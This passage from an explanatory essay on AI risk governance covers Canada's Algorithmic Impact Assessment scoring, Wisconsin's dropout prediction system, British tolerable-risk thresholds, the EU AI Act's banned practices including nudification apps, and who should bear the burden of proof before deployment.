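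The method has no formal step for refusing a project, but if nobody can enforce an essential constraint, the analysis gives a strong reason not to deploy. For example, if a drone has lost its radio link, no one can call off the strike when a bus stops beside the target. Dobbe suggests that system safety could help people decide whether to use AI at all.

Whether analysts find these risks before deployment depends on which losses they include. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that runs alongside development. A team checks the system against a list of known problems, such as biased training data, documents how it dealt with each one and receives a warning about any it cannot avoid. But the paper defines an AI hazard as something that stops a system from doing what its maker intended, so a team could clear every item on the list and still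 deliver software whose intended function causes harm.

### Canada's scoring system

Canadian federal departments complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire from the Treasury Board Secretariat. Answers about the project, the algorithm, the decision, its effects and the data add up to a raw impact score. Other answers, on matters such as consultation and data quality, produce a mitigation score.

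Under the rules as they stood in 2025, mitigation counts only if it reaches 80% of the maximum mitigation score:

final score = raw score, if mitigation is below 80%

final score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation is 80% or more.

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%.

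Suppose a department plans a system with a raw score of 58%. If its mitigation score is 82%, the final score is 0.85 × 58, or 49.3%, and the system moves from Level III to Level II. If its mitigation score is 79%, the final score stays at 58%, the same as if the department had done nothing on the list.

The 15% cap on deductions from the raw score also means that a department can lower a system by one level at most. A system with a raw score of 95% falls only to about 81%, which is still Level IV. The rule reflects the idea that safeguards leave some risk in place. But 15% is a convention applied to every system, and it doesn't measure how much harm the safeguards would prevent in a particular case.

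No score on the questionnaire rules out building a system. A higher level brings stricter requirements, and reviewers can still object. Because the points are added together, a low score for data can offset a high score for effects on people. The questionnaire is therefore more useful for deciding how much scrutiny a system needs than whether it should exist.

### Wisconsin's dropout predictor

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System shows what these procedures might reveal about a real project. About 6,000 students drop out of the state's public schools each year, mostly in the last two grades, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. The department wanted schools to act sooner, so from 2012 it gave them a score for every student in grades 6 to 9, mostly aged 11 to 15.

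The score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates the chance that a student will finish high school on time. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction explains that a score of 60 means 60% of similar students in earlier years graduated on time. The software also sorts students into high, moderate and low risk. Its inputs included race and income, and schools received the results twice a year, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

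In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system with nearly ten years of data and found that it accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out. To measure its effect, they compared students whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a higher-risk label. These students are almost alike apart from the label, so a difference in their graduation rates probably comes from it. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no benefit.

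*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) notes that even an accurate score helps only if someone acts on it. Liu and colleagues report that Wisconsin gave schools no guidance on acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did, so nobody could learn which kinds of help worked.

Perdomo and colleagues also examined whether the state needed individual scores. They proposed using only information about schools and districts to choose whom to help, and argued that this would target help just as efficiently.

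A hypothetical example shows why targeting whole schools can work as well as scoring individual students. Suppose ten schools have 100 students each. In two of them, 30 students will drop out, and in each of the other eight, 2 will, for a total of 76. The state can afford to help 200 students. If it helps everyone in the two schools with the most dropouts, it reaches 60 of the 76, or 79%. Suppose an individual score then gives every student in those two schools a 30% risk. The score is accurate, since 30 in every 100 do leave, but the state would still choose the same 200 students.

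The result depends on how unevenly dropouts are distributed among schools. If all ten schools had seven or eight dropouts each, helping everyone in two of them would reach only about 20% of dropouts, and a good individual score could do much better. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that because Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated, data on whole schools or districts would predict equally reliably. He also thought such data would be far more useful for improving graduation, since a state can send money or train teachers where the need is greatest.

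The early procedures would have raised most of these problems, although it is easier to say so now than it was in 2012.

| Procedure | What it brings out in Wisconsin |
|---|---|
| Three rules | A score does not keep a student in school, so success depends on staff, money and methods that vary between schools |
| HUDERIA's zero questions | School-level figures that the state already had might do the job with less risk |
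| AI Mismatches | Moderate accuracy is enough for offering a tutor, but not for moving a student to a lower track |
| Hazard analysis | The state could not observe what schools did with the scores, so it had no way to correct mistakes |
| Canada's questionnaire | The result would be an impact level, which does not indicate whether the scores help anyone |

Wisconsin may still have been right to build something. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence from Faria and colleagues that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. As well as issuing scores, the programme in that experiment had school teams use the warnings to assign students to support and then check their progress. *Delivery of State-Provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) explored how Wisconsin might adopt the same approach. An assessor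 could reasonably have told the state to organise the support first and then test whether individual scores improved it.

*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) raises a stronger objection, that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, partly by stigmatising the students it labels. If teachers expect less of a student because of a score, even an accurate score can harm that student. But teachers may also notice and help a student they would have overlooked, and the Wisconsin study found no clear effect on graduation in either direction. The objection is a good reason to measure how teachers respond to the scores, and it is stronger where school-level data would work equally well.

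Wisconsin withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Research Agenda* page. The department advised schools to rely on local data while it considered the system's future. Schools had received the scores for 11 years by then.

### How assessments perform in practice

Governments and companies have written many assessment procedures, but researchers have seldom tested them. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 procedures available in November 2022, including Canada's, and noted that it was unclear how well any of them identified or reduced risk. Most evidence therefore comes from individual cases.

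Self-assessment is a weakness because the people who answer the questions often want the project to go ahead. South Wales Police wrote their own data protection assessment for live facial recognition, and the Court of Appeal found it deficient. New York City lets employers judge for themselves whether their hiring software needs a published bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used software that the rule covers, but outsiders cannot easily check.

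Assessors can also reach opposite conclusions about the same system. In Amsterdam, Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved Smart Check, while the Participation Council wanted the city to end it. They were partly answering different questions, since someone can find that a team followed good practice and still believe the city shouldn't use an algorithm for this purpose. Better scoring would not settle that disagreement, but it could reduce disagreements about facts. Saxena and colleagues resolved their disagreements through discussion, so their study doesn't show how often separate teams would put the same idea in the same cell.

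The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in 1980. People can easily change a technology early on, when they know little about its effects, but by the time they understand those effects, change has become expensive. Smart Check's developers could not have measured its live performance in 2019, and by 2023 they had years of work to defend. Early approval can also become outdated. Dobbe cites research showing that organisations tend to drift towards higher risk as they try to save money, so he recommends audits and incident reports throughout a system's use. However, staff may behave differently when they expect an audit, and auditors may lack independence.

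Companies rarely announce ideas they have dropped, so it is hard to know how often an assessment stops a project. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, has both followed and gone against the advice of its outside ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers, but Axon soon announced plans for such drones in schools. It paused the project only after a public outcry, and nine board members resigned.

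Defenders of assessments reply that counting cancelled projects underestimates the value of assessments, because a team that answers the zero questions honestly may narrow or abandon its plans before anyone writes a report. Hello Baby is modest evidence that such changes of purpose are practical, although the county adopted it only after heavy criticism of its screening tool.

In a further defence of these assessments, *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) argues that regulators must rely on the developer's cooperation because only the developer knows a system well enough to assess it. Selbst expects companies to bend the process towards their own interests, but thinks the resulting records can still help outsiders understand the technology and write better rules. The South Wales case supports him on the value of records, since the police assessment gave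 the judges a document to examine for faults, even though it did not stop the cameras.

These replies are a stronger reason to keep doing assessments than to trust a favourable one. Researchers could learn more by giving the same proposals to several independent teams and recording how often the teams agree. They could also register proposals before assessment and track the ones that are never released, which would show how many projects assessments change or stop.

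## How built-in risks limit deployment

When assessors find a risk that no achievable design removes, deploying the system may still be right. In a warehouse, for example, workers might suffer 5 strains per 1,000 shifts under the best software but 15 under human foremen. In other cases, the people in charge have to change the system's purpose or setting, or do without it.

### Five choices

| Choice | What changes | Example |
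|---|---|---|
| Abandon the use | Nobody uses the system for this purpose | Amsterdam shelves its welfare fraud model |
| Narrow the purpose | The task, or what follows from the output | A county uses a family's score to offer help instead of opening an investigation |
| Restrict places or users | Where the system runs, or who may use it | A navy allows automatic missile defence only over empty sea |
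| Change the institution first | Staff, pay, rules or equipment | The warehouse owner installs lifting aids before buying the software |
| Accept the remaining risk openly | Only what people know about it | A hospital publishes the share of sepsis cases its alerts miss |

People can combine these choices, but a change that reduces harm in one place can move some of it elsewhere. Lowering the warehouse quota from 400 items per shift to 300 reduces strains from 5 to 2 per 1,000 shifts. But to send out as many goods as before, the owner needs 1,333 shifts for every 1,000 worked under the old quota, and those lead to about 2.7 strains. Keeping the old quota and adding lifting aids leads to 3 strains per 1,000 shifts. The lower quota thus causes a third fewer strains per shift than lifting aids do, but only about a tenth fewer per item.

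The case for changing the institution goes back to a British coal mine. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, by Chen and Metcalf, describes the mine as one of the places where the word "sociotechnical" originated. Miners there had worked in small, stable teams paid by weight. The owner bought large machines that should have raised output, but they needed many workers at once, which broke up the teams. Discontent and slowdowns cancelled out the gains, and a faster machine would not have brought back the teams. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute concluded that the owner had to treat the machines and the organisation of work as a single system.

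The timing of changes to the social setting matters too. If an agency launches a scoring system and promises to hire more caseworkers later, the system runs in the old setting until they arrive, which may take years. The agency can avoid this by waiting to launch until the new staff are in place.

An organisation that accepts a risk openly should state how large it thinks the risk is, who bears it, why the benefits justify it and when it will review the decision. Amsterdam has not fully done this for the risk of bias among its welfare caseworkers, because it keeps postponing its report on the subject.

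### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has a method for deciding when a remaining risk is too high. It developed the method for nuclear power stations in the late 1980s and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Level of risk | HSE's guideline for a person's yearly risk of death | What follows |
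|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | The activity must stop unless someone lowers the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between the other two levels | The activity may continue if those responsible reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable and keep it under review |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for further measures |

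The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" dates from a 1949 judgment about a death in a coal mine. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose the warehouse runs 50,000 shifts a year and lifting aids would prevent 2 strains per 1,000 shifts, or 100 a year. If each strain costs £1,500 in lost work and pain, the benefit is £150,000 a year. An owner who only compared costs and benefits would refuse to pay £250,000 a year for the aids. The law sets no fixed multiple for gross disproportion, but if a court set it at three, the owner would have to buy the aids at any price up to £450,000 a year.

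British law places this duty on the employer, who controls the shelves and the quota as well as the software. The duty therefore covers built-in risk, which a duty on the vendor cannot.

Few AI harms are measured by a yearly death rate, and there is no agreed tolerable rate for harms such as wrongful fraud investigations. An agency that set one would also have to decide whose risk to measure. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 5% of 1,000 disabled claimants and 0.05% of 99,000 others. That is about 100 people in total, or 0.1% of all claimants. The model would easily meet a 1% limit for the average claimant, but it would exceed that limit fivefold if the agency applied it to disabled claimants, the most exposed group.

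In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents an unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already happening, until they can manage the risk well enough. They may never be able to do so for a built-in risk unless they change the system's purpose or setting. NIST leaves organisations to decide what is unacceptable. The law professor Margot Kaminski points out in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that NIST does not see setting thresholds as its role.

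At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to set their own thresholds for when severe risks from their most advanced models would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin of safety because estimates for rare disasters are so uncertain. For example, if a company considers a 1% chance of disaster intolerable and its estimate could be five times too low, it should stop at an estimate of 0.2%. The paper also recommends that outsiders help set the thresholds. A company can still drop a threshold it set for itself, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

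### What the EU AI Act bans

Some of these limits are law in the European Union. Article 5 of the AI Act bans uses that legislators considered too harmful to allow even with safeguards. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, and two more, on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026. The full wording is in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the 2026 amendments.

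| Banned practice | What stays outside the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people so that they make decisions they would not otherwise make | Cases without actual or likely significant harm |
| Exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | Cases without actual or likely significant harm |
| Generating realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person | Material made with that person's explicit consent |
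| Generating child sexual abuse material | Uses with a defence in national law, such as criminal investigations |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | Scores that do not lead to unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate bad treatment |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Help for a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime |
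| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Targeted collection |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Three purposes, with authorisation |

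Several of these bans depend more on purpose and setting than on technology. A school may not use emotion recognition software on its pupils, but a film archive may use the same software to find sad scenes. The crime prediction ban covers assessments of individuals, so a police force may still buy forecasts of where burglaries will happen.

Police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law that allows such uses. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use and limit its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency, police may start first and apply for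 approval within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete everything.

These rules mainly limit N, the number of people scanned, in the formula for the risk from live facial recognition, N × (c + m × e), and better software does not relax them. The Act allows police to use the technology only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, so London's watchlist of 18,000 people would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

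The European Commission's guidance on the original eight bans is not binding, according to Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025), so the EU's Court of Justice will make the final ruling on what unclear terms mean. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

### The ban on intimate imagery

"Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude, do harm by working as intended, and the more realistic the image, the more it humiliates the victim. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban on these apps, says in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it" instead of reprimanding platforms.

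The ban stops short of that, since a company may sell a model that is merely capable of producing such pictures. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- the system is intended to produce the banned material; or
- people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from it without significant technical changes, and it lacks adequate safeguards.

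Risks built into a system's purpose need a different remedy from risks that internal redesign can remove. An app built to make fake nude images of strangers can't be made safe without defeating its purpose. A general image generator can refuse such requests and still draw landscapes, so its provider has to redesign it to refuse them.

Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, according to the explanatory text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban. A provider therefore cannot defend ineffective safeguards by showing that nobody else has built a better filter. The text's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. William Fry expects that a provider relying only on terms of use would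 struggle to prove its safeguards were adequate.

People who use a system break the ban only if they intend to make the material. Getting it by accident does not break the ban, nor does using a poorly protected system to make lawful pictures. The ban also does not cover cartoons, medical simulations made with consent, or edits that do not expose more of a body, such as a change of background. Doctors may use such images to treat an unconscious patient. Authorities may generate abuse material for criminal proceedings, and testers may generate it to check that a system complies.

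National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services, under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has also published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Approaching app stores and search engines makes sense because many suppliers may be outside the EU, where EU authorities have little direct power over them.

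*The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (Attack of the Fanboy, 2026) reports two critics' concerns about what victims will have to prove. The ban protects only identifiable people, and the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz argues that this sets a higher bar for victims. The researcher Silvia Semenzin wants the person who makes or shares a picture to prove consent, so that victims need not prove that they gave none.

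### The risks that providers need not manage

The AI Act does not ban the systems it classes as high-risk, but Article 9 requires their providers to run a risk management system. The measures follow the usual product-safety order of design, then controls, then information and training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment.

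Schuett described Article 9 in the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as a backup for cases where a system met every other requirement but was still too risky. The provider then had to find the remaining risks and deal with them. Article 9(3) of the final Act limits this duty to risks that can reasonably be reduced or eliminated through the system's development or design, or by providing adequate technical information.

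Suppose the warehouse software counts as high-risk and its best design lowers back strains from 12 to 5 per 1,000 shifts. On a broad reading, the article covers back strain because design can reduce it, so someone must judge the remaining 5 acceptable. On a narrow reading, the article covers only the 7 strains that design can remove, and nobody has to judge the other 5. Neither reading covers a risk that design cannot affect at all, such as the burden that even perfect live facial recognition places on each person it scans.

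The limit on a vendor's legal responsibility is sensible because the vendor cannot rebuild its customer's shelves, and holding it responsible for them would punish it for something it cannot control. The gap this leaves is harmless if someone else is required to deal with the remaining risks.

Part of that job falls to deployers, the organisations that use a system. Under Article 27, some of them must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* gives the wording from before this year's amendments. That wording covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure.

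The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom this may affect and what specific harm they may suffer. It also describes the human oversight and what the deployer will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025, *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*). These topics concern the system's social setting, which Article 9(3) largely leaves out.

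| Deployer | Does Article 27 require an assessment? |
|---|---|
| A city that screens welfare applications | Yes |
| A bank that scores borrowers | Yes |
| A private warehouse that directs its workers | No |
| A private company that screens job applicants | No, unless it provides public services |

The warehouse owner, who could change the shelves and the quota, therefore has no duty under Article 27 of the EU AI Act to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, although ordinary workplace safety law still applies. Where an assessment is required, it does not have to cover whether the deployer needs the system at all. Deployers must notify the authority of the results but do not need its approval, except when police use live facial recognition, where a completed assessment is a condition of authorisation. Other deployers must monitor their systems and suspend them if necessary, so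 they have some duty to act once harm appears.

The gap partly reflects how the law came about. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, explains that the Act is mainly a product safety law and that the European Parliament obtained Article 27 as a compromise, after the Commission's proposal did not adequately protect fundamental rights. He sees the choice of "acceptable" risk as typical of early laws on a new technology, which tolerate some side effects for the expected benefits.

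None of these high-risk duties applies yet. This year's amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by certain EU product safety laws.

### Asking a regulator first, or a court afterwards

European data protection law requires more than notification. Under Article 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation whose own assessment shows a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce must consult the data protection authority before processing personal data. The authority has eight weeks to reply and can take six more in complex cases. If it believes the plan would break the GDPR, it gives written advice and can restrict or ban the processing.

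This is close to a procedure for built-in risk, because it begins when the organisation has no measures left to reduce the risk. But the organisation decides whether the remaining risk is high, and one that wants to go ahead has a reason to rate it as moderate. The authority judges whether the plan is lawful, but a lawful plan may still be a bad idea. Strained backs would count only if they were related to the processing of personal data.

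American product liability law applies after harm has occurred. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) summarises the law and influences state courts. Under it, an injured person who blames a product's design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented or reduced the harm. The claim therefore usually fails if no alternative design could have reduced the risk.

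The Restatement describes a possible exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, such as an exploding cigar that burns a man's face. No safer cigar would explode in the same amusing way, but a court might still find the cigar defective because it is so dangerous and so nearly useless that nobody should have sold it. Under this exception, the maker could not avoid liability by defining the cigar's purpose so narrowly that every design for that purpose is dangerous.

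A nudification app would be a good candidate for this exception. The exception would be much harder to apply to a companion chatbot, because some adults say it helps them. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and not all of them accept the exception. A successful claim leads to compensation rather than a ban, but a company that has to keep paying may withdraw the product.

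### Whether risk regulation is too ready to repair

Kaminski's main criticism of laws like the AI Act is that they take the use of a technology for granted and then try to fix its flaws. She calls this approach "techno-correctionist", a term she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. A law with fewer bans and licences leans more towards repair and is less likely to prevent uses that should not happen at all.

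She also argues that risk regulation works best for harms that people can count. An assessor may omit a loss of dignity because, unlike identity theft, it leaves no record. A number can also conceal a political choice. When American regulators used animal studies to set limits for chemicals in food, they applied a safety factor of 100. The factor looked scientific, but it reflected their judgment of how cautious to be. Canada's 15% deduction for safeguards and the score at which a police camera sends an alert are similar choices.

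Kaminski, writing in 2023 about the draft AI Act, accepts that risk regulation may often be a good enough fit. Her criticism applies well to Article 9(3), which requires providers to manage the risks they can fix and leaves the rest to others. It is less convincing against risk regulation in general, because HSE's method sets a level of risk at which an activity must stop, and Kaminski points out that American rules on medicine and nuclear reactors begin with a ban. The problem is laws that require an assessment without giving anyone the power or duty to refuse.

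### The case against bans

A ban prevents benefits as well as harm. If London's police had to follow the EU's rules, they would probably scan far fewer people, but they would also miss some of the suspects their cameras now find. Under the AI Act, an authority deciding on live facial recognition must consider the harm that would follow if police did not use it, and the Commission must consider a system's likely benefits before it adds a use to the high-risk list.

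Opponents of a ban also point out that it returns the decision to the people who made it before. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, and parole psychiatrists often predicted less well than Burgess's simple score. This objection is strong against a ban based on error rates alone, but weaker when there is a third option, such as a short published checklist or a simpler benefit form.

Users may also move to a less careful supplier. Suppose a careful supplier's product harms r of every 1,000 users, a careless one's harms q, and a share w of the careful supplier's users switch after a ban. The ban reduces harm among those users only if

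w × q < r, or w < r / q.

Suppose an AI system causes 5 harms per 1,000 users and a careless supplier's alternative causes 20. Banning the first system reduces harm only if fewer than a quarter of its users switch to the alternative. If 10% switch, harm falls to 2 per 1,000, but if 40% switch, it rises to 8. A ban that also covers the careless supplier reduces switching, provided the authorities can enforce it.

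The objection is therefore strongest where careful suppliers exist and careless ones are easy to reach, as with hacking models once a similar open-weight model is available. It is weak for nudification apps because no supplier is careful when making fake nude images of strangers. This makes r and q about equal, so a ban helps unless nearly all users switch to another supplier.

A ban can stay in force after the reason for it no longer applies. The evidence against reading emotions from faces concerns existing methods, and a future system that used more information might do much better. A ban based on poor performance should therefore have a review date. A ban based on a system's purpose is less likely to become outdated, because better performance would not remove the harm. For example, arresting peaceful protesters harms them however accurately the software identifies them.

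A ban's wording can also become outdated. Article 5 bans most live facial recognition by police but not searches of stored pictures, which the Act regulates as high-risk. Yet British tests of stored-picture searches found far more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. Kaminski warned of such "cliff effects", in which two similar systems are treated very differently because they fall on opposite sides of a legal line. Legislators can move the line, and the EU must keep Article 5 under review. It added two bans within two years of the Act's entry into force, but removing a ban that no longer serves its purpose may be harder.

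### Who decides, and who has to prove it

When evidence is scarce, whether a product is used often depends on who has the burden of proof. An American drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but most AI systems can go on sale without such proof and stay in use despite doubts. Wang and colleagues want to reverse the burden for predictive optimization by making developers show that a system is not harmful.

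A simple calculation shows when such a reversal makes sense. Let p be the chance that a system does more harm than good, L the net loss if people use it and it does, and G the net benefit they give up if they refuse a good one. Using the system is the better bet when

p < G / (G + L).

If an AI system's possible loss equals its possible benefit, a chance of loss below 50% is enough to justify deployment. If the loss is nine times as large as the benefit, the chance must be below 10%. A bad film recommendation service does little harm, so critics can reasonably bear the burden of proof. A tool that can separate a child from its family risks a much larger loss, so its developer should have to provide good evidence before deploying it. Irreversible harm increases the possible loss, while a small trial that people can leave reduces it.

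The formula does not specify who should estimate L. Engineers know best how far a design can reduce the number of strains, and a vendor can reasonably be held responsible for reaching that minimum. The employer or agency that controls the setting should answer for staffing, equipment and quotas. But whether a city should use an algorithm to search for welfare fraud at all is a political question, and experts who answer it by choosing a cutoff take the decision away from voters. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, whom Kaminski cites, calls this the "science charade".

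An elected council could decide such questions before a project begins, when refusing is still easy. It would need an independent estimate of the built-in risk, because the vendor and the department both have reasons to understate it. It should also hear from the people the system will judge. Kaminski warns that repeated consultation can overburden the communities most likely to be harmed, so the council should pay them for their time and consult them while it can still reject the system. If it approves the system, it can set an end date, after which the department must show from its own results that the harm stayed within the limit.
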